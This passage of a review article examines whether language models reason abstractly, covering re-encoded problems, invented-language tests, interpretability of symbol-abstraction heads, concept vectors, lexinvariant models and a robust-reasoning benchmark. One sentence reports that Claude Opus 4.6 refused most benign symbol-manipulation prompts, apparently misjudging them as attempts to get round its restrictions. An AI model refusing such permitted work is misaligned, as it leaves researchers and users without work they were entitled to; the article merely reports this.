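Which form is easier can also vary from problem to problem. A proof that two angles are equal may take one line in Euclidean form and a page of algebra in coordinates. An average over many problems could then show no difference between forms even though each problem was much easier in one of them. Solving a problem in all three forms is still an achievement, since it requires several methods. But a failure in one form is hard to interpret unless the tester has compared the lengths of the solutions. Renaming the corners of the triangle would be a much stricter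 re-encoding, because every step of the solution would stay the same.

### Stories, equations and code

A study from July 2026 presents mathematics problems as stories, symbolic equations and equations in words, each with and without code. The last two forms can be very close. For example, "Three times a number, plus two, is fourteen" matches 3x + 2 = 14 phrase by phrase, and in both cases the solver subtracts 2, divides by 3 and gets 4.

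A story problem adds a step because the solver must set up the equation before solving it. For example, if three identical notebooks and a £2 pen cost £14 in total, the solver must identify the notebook price as the unknown and include the pen in the total. This gives 3x + 2 = 14, so each notebook costs £4. The solver may also have to ignore irrelevant details. A model could therefore score lower on stories than on equations because it has trouble setting up the equation, which is a large part of what story problems are meant to test.

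Having a model write code can help show whether it struggles with calculation or with setting up the problem. If a program does the arithmetic, calculation errors should almost disappear in all three forms, and any remaining deficit on stories would point to trouble with the setup. If code improved the story scores, the result would be harder to interpret. Writing a program also makes a model define its variables, so the code might have helped with the calculation or with organizing the problem. A similar ambiguity arose with letter strings, where GPT-4 used code both to count letters and to apply the rule.

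### Science problems with the same form

*IsoSci*, a July 2026 benchmark, extends the idea of equivalence to pairs of problems from different sciences. Two simple problems illustrate this. In the first, a force accelerates a 2-kilogram mass at 5 metres per second squared, so the force is 10 newtons. In the second, a current of 2 amperes flows through a 5-ohm resistor, so the voltage is 10 volts. Solving either problem requires recalling one law and multiplying two numbers.

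Replacing "mass" with "current" and "acceleration" with "resistance" turns a force calculation using Newton's second law into a voltage calculation using Ohm's law. The two problems are solved in the same way, but they are not re-encodings of a single problem, because the solver has to know both laws. Stating both laws in the questions would bring the pair much closer to a re-encoding, but it would also remove the need to recall the right law, which is part of solving science problems.

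### Languages described but never shown

In the tests described so far, models could compare an unfamiliar form with examples or facts. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* instead described invented languages in plain English and asked models to use them without any sample answers. The paper challenges the strong version of the "stochastic parrot" claim, that language models only reuse superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. The invented languages combined features that are rare or unknown in real ones, so relying on those patterns would often lead to wrong answers.

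The researchers collected 50 responses per task from each of five models: GPT-4o, OLMo 2, the base version of Llama 3, and Qwen3 with and without extended reasoning. Their table of model details lists GPT-4 instead of GPT-4o. They also searched eight large collections of training text for key phrases and answers. The only match was a fragment about zero as a space symbol, which appeared in unrelated documents.

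One group of tasks used pairs of letters that are rare in English, such as "vf" and "qt". The models wrote an ordinary story, a story in English after seeing a list of the pairs, or a story in a language built from them. This table gives the median share of rare pairs in the text, in per cent, after the researchers had removed material such as repeated instructions:

| | Ordinary story | English story after the list | Story in the new language |
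|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.2 | 56.6 |
| OLMo 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0 | 2.1 | 62.9 |

Merely seeing the list had a small effect, so these models were responding to the prompt's instructions for using it. Llama showed no reliable difference between the last two tasks. But the measure counts letter pairs regardless of meaning, so a model could score well by stringing together pairs from the list at random, without telling a story.

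In the next group, the models wrote English with an extra, irrelevant verb ending in -qw beside each normal verb. When the prompt just called the extra verb irrelevant, the two verbs were usually close in meaning, with a median cosine similarity of 0.90. When the prompt added that the extra verb should feel random, the median fell to 0.20, and similarity fell for all five models. The models were clearly responding to a description of how meanings should relate, but they did not always follow the grammar. GPT-4o wrote "The king lovedqw sleep his daughter dearly", which puts the ending on the verb that the sentence needs instead of the extra one. The similarity measure doesn't penalize this mistake.

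### Translating between invented languages

The translation tasks are the most informative because they have answer keys. In one, the models had to translate "Mary spoke to her mother. Her mother smiled" from invented language A into invented language B. The first sentence changes as follows:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | Mary Marypq-gvijw gjyqazkqw | Mary gjyqazkjx pxmqiMary |
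| Order | Mary, her mother, spoke | Mary, spoke, her mother |
| Past tense | -qw | -jx |
| Mary's mother | "Mary's mother" | "she-before-Mary" |

In language B, -qw marks the future, so a model that copies the ending changes the meaning. The prompt included one worked example, "he-before-before-John" for John's grandfather, which gave the models a pattern for the family terms.

Qwen3 with reasoning sometimes matched the key exactly. Several of its other answers were correct except for a missing k in "gjyqazk", which looks more like a copying error than a misunderstanding of the grammar. The paper also reports that all five models came closer to the key than random strings did, but this is a very low bar. Llama sometimes repeated the sentence in language A, which shares the name Mary and most of the verb with the correct answer, so the untranslated sentence would have been a better control.

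A second language removes this problem by using digits and punctuation, which the prompt spells out in words so the models can't copy them. "Her mother's cat was happy" becomes 354075608095!-. 354 is "her", 756 is "mother's", 8 is "cat" and 95 is "was". The exclamation mark expresses happiness, each 0 between words is a space, and the dash ends the sentence. The prompt also asks for "His cat's father was sad", which reverses the family relation.

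Qwen3 matched all 26 characters of the two sentences in a few of its 50 answers with reasoning. The median similarity of its answers to the key was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo and Llama. An exact match is very unlikely to occur by chance, and the answer does not resemble ordinary text, so these few successes are strong evidence against the claim that models only reuse superficial patterns. However, they come from one model, and the researchers present them as proof only that such behaviour exists, not that it is reliable, humanlike or a form of reasoning.

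These tasks also differ from the other tests because the model re-encodes the problem itself. It receives a sentence and a mapping, both explained in English, and must express tense, possession and kinship in new symbols. Doing this correctly requires following those relations, but a model could translate into the digit language by rule and still be unable to solve a puzzle written in it. The steep decline from letters to digits suggests that unfamiliar symbols make even translation harder, although the two languages also have different grammars, so the symbols may account for only part of the decline.

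## Evidence from inside the model

Two models can reach the same accuracy by different means. Researchers can expose the difference by changing how the problem is encoded, or look for it in the models' internal calculations. Looking inside a model requires access to its weights, so most such work is on openly available models or small ones that researchers train themselves.

A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes a text, including the vectors that represent each token at each layer. Attention heads are components that move information between tokens. For each token, a head calculates how well the earlier tokens match it and copies information from the best matches.

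A model can have similar activations for two encodings of a problem without using those activations to answer, so researchers also change some activations and check whether the answer changes as predicted. In activation patching, for example, they copy activations from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another.

### How a head turns a word into a role

Yang and colleagues looked inside Llama3-70B as it completed the patterns ABA and ABB. Each prompt contains two finished groups of three tokens and one unfinished group, for example:

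cup tree cup, lamp fish lamp, road song …

The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "road". If the finished groups were "cup tree tree" and "lamp fish fish", the pattern would be ABB and the answer "song". The structure is defined by which tokens match, so changing the words while keeping the pattern is a symbol substitution. The researchers chose the tokens at random, so the model could not rely on words that often occur together. It still completed 95% of the prompts correctly.

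They found that the model does this in three stages. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads work out the role of each token. At the last word of "cup tree cup", such a head works roughly as follows:

1. It compares the vector for this "cup" with the vectors for earlier tokens. The best match in the group is the "cup" at the start.
2. It takes information from the matching token. Other heads might copy the word itself, but this one copies mainly the word's position in the group.
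3. It adds this information to the vector for the last "cup", which now carries the role "same as the first".

The last word of "lamp fish lamp" gets the same role, although the two groups have no words in common. In "cup tree tree", the last word gets the role "same as the second".

In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads collect the roles of the last words in the finished groups and predict the role of the missing word. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word that fits this role in the unfinished group, "road", and copy it as the answer.

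To check that the early heads carry roles and not words, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts like these, shortened to one finished group:

| Prompt | Pattern | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| cup tree cup, road song … | ABA | road |
| tree cup cup, song road … | ABB | road |

In both prompts, the finished group ends in "cup" and the correct answer is "road". The researchers copied each head's output at the last "cup" from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the output encodes only the word "cup", the answer should stay the same. If it encodes "same as the second", the model should apply that role to "road song" and shift towards "song", which is wrong for both original prompts. Copying the output produced this shift for a fairly small set of heads.

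The model also depended on these heads. As the researchers disabled the most influential heads of any one type, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead disabled the least influential heads in the same layers, they had to disable almost all of them to lower the probability as much.

This is strong evidence of structurally grounded abstraction on a simple task, but the heads' outputs still keep some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why a problem's content often affects how well models reason. The task also requires only noticing that two tokens are the same, whereas a letter-string puzzle requires recognizing that one letter follows another in a given alphabet. The experiment doesn't show that the same heads can do that.

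Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, traced the three stages in three families of models. The stages were already detectable when the models had seen too few examples to be accurate. With one example in the prompt, accuracy was 17%, but it rose to 88% when Wessel patched in activations from prompts with a different number of examples. Patches from the induction stage worked even between prompts that had no tokens in common, as one would expect if the patched activations carried roles.

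### Why some models develop these heads

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small models from scratch on the same two patterns, with one finished group in each prompt. The models used the design of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They developed symbol abstraction heads, so Li and Webb could vary the training data and see when the heads formed.

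The researchers averaged a model's activations at the last word of the finished group, separately for ABA and ABB prompts. They then took the activations in a new ABA prompt, subtracted the ABA average and added the ABB average. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the model then gives the answer that ABB requires. A high flip rate means that the model encodes the pattern in much the same way whatever the words are, and uses this encoding to answer.

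More varied training data raised the flip rate:

| What the researchers varied | Less varied data | Flip rate (%) | More varied data | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | about 0 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Words in the vocabulary | 50 | 0 | 500 | close to 100 |
| Patterns, with 100 words | 2 | 5 | 10 | 95 |
| Words that always had the same role | 100% | about 0 | 0% | 98 |

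The last row clearly shows models reaching equal accuracy in different ways. When every word always had the same role, half appeared only as A and half only as B, so a model could identify the pattern from the last word alone, without checking which earlier word it matched. All the models in this comparison were almost perfectly accurate on new prompts that kept these roles, but their flip rates ranged from 98% to almost zero.

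Li and Webb then swapped the roles of the two sets of words, a symbol substitution. Models trained on fixed roles failed this test with a vocabulary of 100 words but passed it with larger vocabularies, perhaps because one relation is easier to learn than the roles of thousands of words.

The comparison of two and ten patterns is harder to interpret because the ten patterns were also longer and some used a third symbol. Longer training can have a similar effect to more varied data. Models trained with 50 or 100 words first solved the task without the symbolic mechanism, but their flip rates rose sharply much later in training.

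The models' design mattered much less. Li and Webb took the transformer, the standard design for language models, and removed several features that might help with abstraction. The flip rate stayed at 90% or above. It reached 100% in a simpler network with no attention heads, though they don't know how that network implements the mechanism.

The researchers conclude that varied data, not architecture, is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms. The experiments support this for small models and simple patterns. But the small models applied the pattern differently from Llama3-70B, without symbolic induction or retrieval heads, so the study explains the origin of only part of the larger model's mechanism.

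### Concepts in different formats

Changing a prompt's language or format is a stronger test than changing its words. In 2025, Opiełka and colleagues looked for internal representations that stay the same under these larger changes, a condition they write as f(t(x)) = f(x). They tested two Llama 3.1 models on three verbal concepts: opposites, categories and translation. The prompts gave examples of a concept as open questions in English, open questions involving another language, or multiple-choice questions.

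They began with function vectors, which other researchers had introduced as compact representations of a task. To make one, researchers take a prompt such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?" and spoil its examples, as in "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?". They then patch each head's average activation from intact prompts into the spoiled one. The head's effect is

P("dirty", with the patch) − P("dirty", without it),

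where P is the probability that the model gives to that answer. The sum of the outputs of the most influential heads is the function vector.

Function vectors were not invariant. Those from multiple-choice prompts resembled one another even when the concepts differed, and they had little in common with those from open questions. Opiełka and colleagues therefore chose heads differently. For each head, they calculated how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts, then measured how well these similarities matched a table with 1 for pairs that shared a concept and 0 for all other pairs. They call the vectors from the three heads that matched best concept vectors. For the same verbal concept, these vectors had an average similarity of about 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions.

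The researchers could not find such a representation for "previous" or "next". No head scored above 0.16 on these concepts, whereas the best score for verbal concepts was 0.75. The larger model was still 98% accurate on familiar lists, such as days of the week, and 62% accurate on unfamiliar sequences, so it must have used some other method.

Opiełka and colleagues connect this to failures on altered alphabets. On 20 letter-string puzzles per alphabet, the larger model's accuracy fell from 35% in the ordinary alphabet to zero when 10 or 20 letters had been moved. Its activations formed a separate cluster for each task, with no sign of a shared concept of "next". They argue that a model without a reusable concept of order has trouble with new sequences.

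The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is only a correlation. The model was already wrong on most puzzles in the ordinary alphabet. As the researchers acknowledge, their method tests for linear representations, and the model might encode "next" in a more complicated way. The tasks may also involve different concepts, since "next" means the following day when the prompt contains Monday, but in some of the unfamiliar sequences it means the nearest word after an asterisk, skipping any dots.

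A different problem is that the concept vectors for opposites were sometimes correct when the model's answer was wrong. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) examined how such vectors affect answers, using seven concepts and four models. They ranked heads by how well each one represented a concept across formats, and separately by how much each one drove the answer. At most four heads appeared in the top 20 of both rankings.

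The difference is visible when they add vectors to a running model. In one example, a prompt mixed pairs of opposites with translations into French and ended with "salty". Without intervention, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation. The researchers then added a vector for "opposite" taken from prompts in one of the three formats. The table shows which token gained the most probability, in percentage points:

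| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | sweet, +56 | sweet, +49 |
| Open questions in French | su (as in "sucré"), +31 | sweet, +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions | opening bracket, +53 | sweet, +35 |

The function vectors carried over their original format, while the concept vectors made the model favour "sweet" each time. But concept vectors had little effect unless the prompt already contained examples of the concept. The researchers suggest that the concept heads may detect the task and pass it on to the heads that carry it out, or that they may be a backup the model seldom uses.

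Function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular in different formats, which suggests that the model shares little of this part of its processing between them. This isn't necessarily evidence against abstraction, since even an equivariant solver has to write "(d)" in a multiple-choice test and "cold" in an open-ended one.

Yang and colleagues found that symbolic induction heads, which complete ABA patterns, are largely the same heads that produce function vectors, with a correlation of 0.82 between the two measures. A mechanism that handles any choice of words may therefore still depend on the prompt's format.

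### Inferring a hidden rule

A concept vector can be present even when the model answers incorrectly, as can the converging representations of renamed actions in QwQ-32B. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, directly compared successful and unsuccessful runs on a task from brain research.

In each round, a person or model sees one of four invented words, such as "baf" or "teq", and chooses left or right. A correct choice earns $5 or $25, and an error earns nothing. Later, the correct choice for every word reverses without warning. Anyone who has understood that there are two sets of rules can reverse all four choices after a single error, while someone who has learned four separate associations has to relearn them one by one.

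Zeng and Wang counted a run as showing inference if accuracy right after the first error was significantly above chance. This happened in only 16.2% of runs with openly available models in their original form, but was more common in larger models and in people. In the runs that showed inference, this accuracy was over 90% for people and about 80% for models. The researchers see this as a striking similarity, but they had selected these runs for high accuracy at that point.

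Inside the models, they looked for a representation of the current rules that was the same for every word. They trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets of rules apart from the activations for one pair of words, then tested it on another pair. They also measured whether changing the rules moved the activations for each word in the same direction, on a scale where 1 means perfectly parallel:

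| | Runs without inference | Runs with inference |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy on the other words (%) | 75.4 | 85.0 |
| How parallel the changes were | 0.41 | 0.50 |

Zeng and Wang describe this as an abstract geometry that emerges selectively during inference, but their figures show a difference of degree. Even without inference, the classifier did much better than chance, and just before a new word appeared, a similar test gave about 90%. Part of the difference may also come from model size, since larger models showed inference more often and tended to represent the rules more clearly.

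Interventions give better evidence that the representation matters. The researchers trained models to make the changes between conditions more parallel, without training them to predict the task's text. This training raised the share of runs with inference from 16.2% to 43.2%. Training the higher layers raised accuracy by about 21 points, while training the lower layers raised it by five, which was not statistically significant. This fits the finding that the rules were clearest in the higher layers. But for this training, the researchers had to group activations by the hidden set of rules, which may have taught the models what to keep track of as well as how to represent it. Ordinary training on examples of the task worked better, raising the share to 76.1%.

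### Separate routes for formal and natural language

Other evidence suggests that models often handle two versions of a problem separately. *Reasoning Compartmentalization*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses pairs of logically identical reasoning tasks, one written in a formal language and the other in natural language. Models did consistently worse on the natural language versions. The two versions activated largely separate representations, and what a model learned from one helped little with the other.

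The researchers then trained models to translate the natural-language problems into formal ones. This significantly improved reasoning, but the representations of the two forms remained largely distinct, and learning still transferred little between them. After changing the models' activations directly, they concluded that the training had improved "routing", the connections between the models' separate ways of handling each form.

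This is evidence against the idea that a model extracts one abstract structure from every encoding and reasons about that. It fits the many cases in which models translated a disguised problem back into a familiar form. But it doesn't show that either mechanism lacks abstraction, because a model could have two that each follow the relations in a problem, just as a programmer can write the same algorithm in two languages. The natural-language versions may also be harder because the model has to set the problem up first, as with story problems in mathematics.

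*Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) describes the worst case, in which a model learns the same structure separately for every form it takes. If the same facts appeared in English and Swahili, for example, the model would need to learn each fact twice and use some of its limited capacity to store the copy. Such a model could do well on two familiar encodings and still have no mechanism for a third.

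### A frozen model with a new input layer

Yun and colleagues obtained near-perfect scores by retraining only the input layer of LLaMA2-7b, which helps show where a failure on a new encoding can arise.

The input layer is a table that gives each token the same vector regardless of the surrounding tokens. It can't compare the parts of a puzzle, so the model's frozen core must have done that. But the new vectors may have led the core to use calculations that suit the particular test.

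A second experiment replaced written descriptions with pictures. Yun and colleagues trained a small image-processing network from scratch and connected it to the frozen model. ACRE, the test about which objects make a board light up, gave the clearest result. LLaMA2-7b scored 26.4% with written descriptions of the scenes, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. It scored 95.5% with the trained network, while GPT-4o scored 62.6% without such training. The network received each object as a separate picture, so it could not have identified on its own which objects mattered.

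The researchers had already cut the objects out of the scenes, though. When the network had to process whole scenes, average accuracy on ACRE fell from 93% to 75%, so finding the objects was evidently a substantial part of the problem.

Input training did not help on every test. On ARC, the retrained model still did poorly, which Yun and colleagues attribute to the puzzles' complexity and length. They also used MEWL, a test in which the solver learns new words from pictures and chooses among five options. The frozen model with the trained network scored 100% on words for colours and 99.5% on words for numbers, but only 17.3% on words for spatial relations, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing.

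The retrained input layer also didn't work on new kinds of puzzle without more training. After training on one layout, the model needed only about 80 examples of another to perform about as well as a model trained on all 8,000, mostly because the symbols were already familiar.

These results suggest that failures can arise in different parts of a model. On ACRE, LLaMA2-7b's core could solve the problems, but the model lacked a suitable way of feeding them into the core. Some concept vectors were correct even when the answer was wrong, which suggests that those failures occurred closer to the output. For spatial relations, the core may have been inadequate, or the image network may not have supplied the information the core needed.

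A re-encoding test normally doesn't retrain the model's input layer, so the model has to connect the new encoding to a suitable mechanism using the prompt alone. If accuracy falls, the model failed to make that connection. This limits the model's use on unfamiliar problems, but it doesn't show that the mechanism is missing.

### Building the invariance in

A designer can also prevent a model from relying on familiar symbols in the first place. Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, built models that give a text the same probability after any one-for-one replacement of its symbols:

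p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(π(x₁), …, π(xₙ)),

where π is the replacement. For such a model, "a big banana" is exactly as likely as "e cop cekeke".

This condition also makes the model's predictions equivariant, meaning that each possible next symbol is as likely as its counterpart in the disguised text. The probability of the next symbol is the probability of the text with that symbol divided by the probability of the text without it, and π changes neither. The guarantee holds only when the replacement covers the whole text, so disguising a puzzle but leaving its instructions in ordinary letters could still change the predictions.

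An ordinary language model learns a fixed vector for each token. Huang and colleagues instead gave each symbol a new random vector in every text and kept it the same throughout that text, so the model could learn nothing about any particular symbol. Strictly, this is guaranteed only for the average over all possible random vectors, which a single draw approximates.

A model that doesn't know what any letter means can still learn to predict English because patterns of repetition give the letters away. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any language, the average difference between the predictions of an ideal lexinvariant model and the true probabilities falls below a chosen limit ε with high probability once the text has about

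d / ε⁴

symbols, where d is the number of different symbols and the formula leaves out slower-growing factors. Halving the error in this guarantee therefore takes about 16 times as much text.

The model learned quickly when the symbols were single characters. After 511 characters, its perplexity was 3.38, compared with 2.00 for a standard model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among, so lower is better. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the gap with the standard model closed much more slowly, because most tokens appear rarely or never in a short text.

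The lexinvariant models were also better at tasks that depend only on the symbols in the prompt. In one task, the prompt lists pairs, such as A → 2 and C → 4, and the model has to give the partner of one symbol. Among models trained on characters from a large mixed collection of text, the lexinvariant model was 91.8% accurate and the standard model 48.5%. On a task about rearranging symbols, the accuracies were 59.4% and 27.7%, respectively.

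An equivariant model can still use familiar patterns. Huang and colleagues trained a small network to read the original letters from the lexinvariant model's activations. By the end of a disguised English text, it recovered the cipher with an average precision of 99.6%. In a text about a "zat" that blew off in the wind, it first gave several candidates for z and then settled on b. The lexinvariant model had in effect learned to decipher English, so it could apply the English spelling patterns it had learned to text in any set of letters.

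A lexinvariant model also can't use knowledge that is tied to particular symbols. It couldn't use the fact that l follows k unless the prompt showed the order of the alphabet, so the ordinary letter-string puzzle would be no easier for it than one in a shuffled alphabet. Its accuracy wouldn't drop when the alphabet was shuffled, but it might be low on both puzzles. Huang and colleagues consider the design too restrictive for most practical uses, because the text would have to define every word and fact the model needed.

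They also tried a compromise in which each token had a 20% chance of receiving a random vector and otherwise kept its learned one. On BIG-Bench tasks, this model was 25% more likely to do better than a standard model of similar size than to do worse. The gains were mainly on tasks that involve retrieving information.

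## Telling contextually evoked from structurally grounded abstraction

Researchers can't safely infer whether a model can reason abstractly from whether it keeps its accuracy on re-encoded problems, though they often do. A model that follows the relations in a problem can still make mistakes in an unfamiliar encoding, and one that needs familiar cues can sometimes keep its accuracy by restoring them. More targeted tests can help if the competing explanations predict different results.

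### The argument from failure

The case against abstract reasoning usually runs as follows:

1. A solver that uses a problem's structure gives corresponding answers to equivalent versions of the problem.
2. The model's answers do not correspond.
3. Therefore, the model does not use the structure.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but premise 2 requires the versions to be equivalent, and a small mistake can make them differ. Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, gave five models algebra problems as stories and as matching equations. In one story, George takes a bus out of town at 20 miles per hour and walks back at 3, and the trip takes six hours. The matching equation, x(1/20 + 1/3) = 6, gives the one-way distance, about 15.7 miles. But the story asks how far George went, which a reader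 could reasonably take to mean the round trip, about 31.3 miles. A model that gave the round-trip distance for the story would look inconsistent even though it had understood the problem.

Premise 1 holds only for a solver that never runs out of memory or attention. Someone who understands multiplication and can work out 48 × 39 on paper may well get XLVIII × XXXIX wrong. Developmental psychologists call such extra burdens "task demands". Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that language models scored lower on analogies, reflective reasoning, word prediction and judgments of grammar when the test method demanded more of them. The difference was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. If a small model loses more accuracy than a large one after re-encoding, this may be partly because it copes less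 well with the extra work.

Premise 1 would be more defensible with the condition "if it has the resources to solve both versions". This condition also weakens the conclusion, because the model may lack either a grasp of the structure or the resources to apply it.

Yun and colleagues think it is too strict to demand success without adaptation. They cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that a thermostat's control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if attached to other devices. Systems with richer perception and behaviour are much harder to move to a new setting without adaptation, so easy transfer can be a sign of simplicity. Yun and colleagues conclude that easy transfer is a poor measure of whether a model is humanlike, though it still matters to people who want one model to handle many tasks cheaply.

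### Disks, monsters and globes

People also find some versions of a problem far harder than others. The best-known evidence comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and, in its small version, three disks of different sizes. The solver moves one disk at a time from the top of a pile and may never put a disk on a smaller one. Psychologists have re-encoded the puzzle as stories about monsters that hold globes:

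| Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|
| A disk | A globe | A monster |
| The peg that the disk is on | The monster that holds the globe | The size of the monster's globe |
| Moving a disk to another peg | Passing a globe to another monster | Changing the size of a globe |
| Only the smallest disk on a peg can move | Only the largest globe that a monster holds can move | Of the monsters with globes of the same size, only the largest can change its globe |
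| A disk can't join a smaller disk | A globe can't go to a monster that holds a larger one | A globe can't become the same size as a larger monster's globe |

All three versions have the same positions and moves between them, but people took about twice as long to solve Monster Change as Monster Move. In 1985, Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon compared a wider range of versions and found that the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the original puzzle with disks.

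Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, explain this by the limits of working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. To check a move in Monster Move, the solver compares globes that already exist. In Monster Change, the solver has to imagine a globe at its new size and then compare it with another. Kotovsky and Kushmerick built a computer model of the solver with room for about five items in working memory. Remembering a single rule of Monster Change initially takes up four or five of those places, which leaves almost no room for planning.

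The pattern of moves supports this account. People first spent a long time making slow moves that brought them no closer to the goal. Once they had mastered the rules, they finished quickly and with few errors, at a similar speed in every version. Reducing the load also helps. In *Thinking With a Mouse*, people who could manipulate the globes directly solved Monster Change in half the time of those who used paper and pencil.

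Some psychologists instead attribute the difficulty to everyday knowledge about actions. On their account, versions are hard when people have to abandon their first idea of what an action does. If so, people also depend partly on familiar cues, and the difference between them and language models is one of degree.

The human results measure time, whereas most tests of language models measure accuracy, but a time limit turns slowness into failure. If the easy version takes everyone two minutes and the hard one 32, then under a ten-minute limit everyone passes the first and fails the second. A cap on a model's tokens can have the same effect. The human case therefore refutes premise 1 as it stands. It doesn't show that load explains any particular model's failure, since a model can reread its prompt and its memory isn't limited to five items.

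### Broken words and crowded contexts

Language models have processing limits of their own. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) looked for them by altering the text of 2024 and 2025 AIME problems in 13 reversible ways, such as spelling every word backwards or alternating the words of two problems. The prompt told the model how to undo each alteration, except for one that needed no explanation.

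Two of the changes wrote the text into a grid along a winding path, either across the rows or down and up the columns. The word "triangles" would look like this:

| Direction | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across | tri | gna | les |
| Down and up | tgl | rne | ias |

In a real problem the rows are much longer, so the path across keeps the letters of most words together, though it reverses every other row. The path down and up scatters them, so a model receives tokens made from letters that don't belong together.

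On the 2024 exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the problems when the text ran across the grid and 65% when it ran down and up. Qwen3-30B, an openly available reasoning model, fell from 16% to about 1%. Both grids contain the same questions, so the mathematics can't explain the difference. Gemini evidently could do the mathematics in at least some of the problems it failed in the harder grid.

Across all 13 changes, accuracy dropped by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B, a small open model. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped by 52%, almost as much as Nemotron-7B, but accuracy alone is a misleading comparison of their reasoning because Claude refused to process most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified these prompts as attempts to get round its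 restrictions.

Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open models' reasoning is overfitted to ordinary text. The simpler explanation that the models couldn't recover the question, and so never got to the mathematics, fits the evidence just as well. When the text ran around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens and solved none of the problems. The researchers scored only the final answers, so their results don't show how often a model decoded the question correctly. A tester could find out by having the model decode the text in one session and solve the decoded problem in another.

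A second experiment removed the decoding. The researchers put several ordinary problems in one prompt, asked the model to solve them in order, and scored only the last. All five open models, with between 7 billion and 120 billion parameters, became less accurate on the last problem as the number of earlier problems increased. The encoding stayed the same, so earlier work can evidently interfere with later work. The same could happen when a model has to write a long decoding before it starts on the solution.

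Golikov and colleagues call this attention dilution. While the models they examined worked on the last of four problems, the middle and later layers gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier ones. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that the misplaced attention caused the errors. Some responses also reached the 128,000-token limit, which would lower accuracy for a different reason. The proprietary models held up better, so the effect may be more avoidable than the researchers suggest.

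Extra calculation doesn't explain every difference between encodings. When Nath and colleagues had models write programs instead of answering directly, some that had done badly before showed considerable ability. But the gap between a model's performance on its best and worst encodings did not consistently narrow, and for Llama 3.3 70B it grew. However, writing a valid program is itself a new demand on the model.

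### The argument from survival

The opposite argument has a similar form:

1. A solver that relies on familiar cues fails when a tester removes them.
2. The model does not fail.
3. Therefore, the model does not rely on familiar cues.

Premise 1 is again the weak point, because a solver may be able to recover the cues that re-encoding removed. QwQ-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro both recognized Blocksworld when it was written with random strings. Some of the stronger models in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) likewise named the famous probability puzzle when given a disguised version of it.

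Answers alone can't expose a solver that works by translation. Suppose that H solves problems only in the familiar encoding, M is the re-encoding, and M⁻¹ reverses it. Given the disguised problem M(x), the solver translates it back, solves it and translates the answer:

M(H(M⁻¹(M(x)))) = M(H(x)).

This is exactly the condition for equivariance. The solver meets it even if H is nothing more than a list of memorized answers.

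There is a good case that such a solver grasps the structure when nobody has told it what the strings stand for. To recognize Blocksworld behind random strings, a model has to notice that one action requires a clear object and an empty hand, that another reverses its effect, and so on. Matching one whole system of relations to another is close to what psychologists mean by analogy. Webb and colleagues defended GPT-4's translation of letter strings into numbers on similar grounds.

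However, translation may require very little understanding. With the key in the prompt, a model can replace one symbol at a time without knowing what any of them means. Once it has decoded an exam question from 2024, it may remember the answer instead of working it out. GPT-5.4's small drop on the benchmark of altered exam problems is therefore strong evidence that it can decode text, but weak evidence about how it does mathematics. Translation also requires a familiar problem to translate into, so a solver that depends on it would fail if the rules were new as well as the names.

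Each side is right about a different ability. A model that finds the correspondence without a key shows that it grasps the relations that define the problem. But it may solve the familiar version either by following those relations or by recalling a standard solution. A tester can investigate which it does by using rules with no familiar counterpart, or by changing the rules while keeping the familiar names.

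### What each explanation predicts

A useful diagnostic has to distinguish a solver that depends on cues from one that follows the structure but finds the new form costly, since both lose accuracy. The table adds this possibility to the two working labels:

| Diagnostic | Contextually evoked | Structurally grounded | Structurally grounded, but the new form is costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a fresh code for each problem | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays level | Accuracy falls, but less when the model has more tokens |
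| Replace the symbols gradually | Accuracy falls most when the revealing cues disappear | Accuracy stays level | Accuracy falls in step with the added work |
| Supply the key | Accuracy recovers as the model restores the cues | Little changes | Accuracy recovers if the difficulty lay in working out the code |
| Teach a rule in one code and test it in another | Practice helps only in the first code | Practice helps at once in the second code | Practice helps in the second code after a slow start |
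| Ask for the rule | The model states a familiar or incorrect rule | The model states the right rule and applies it | The model states the right rule but often misapplies it |
| Transfer internal representations between codes | The answer doesn't change in the way the structure predicts | The answer changes as predicted | The answer changes as predicted, with more errors |
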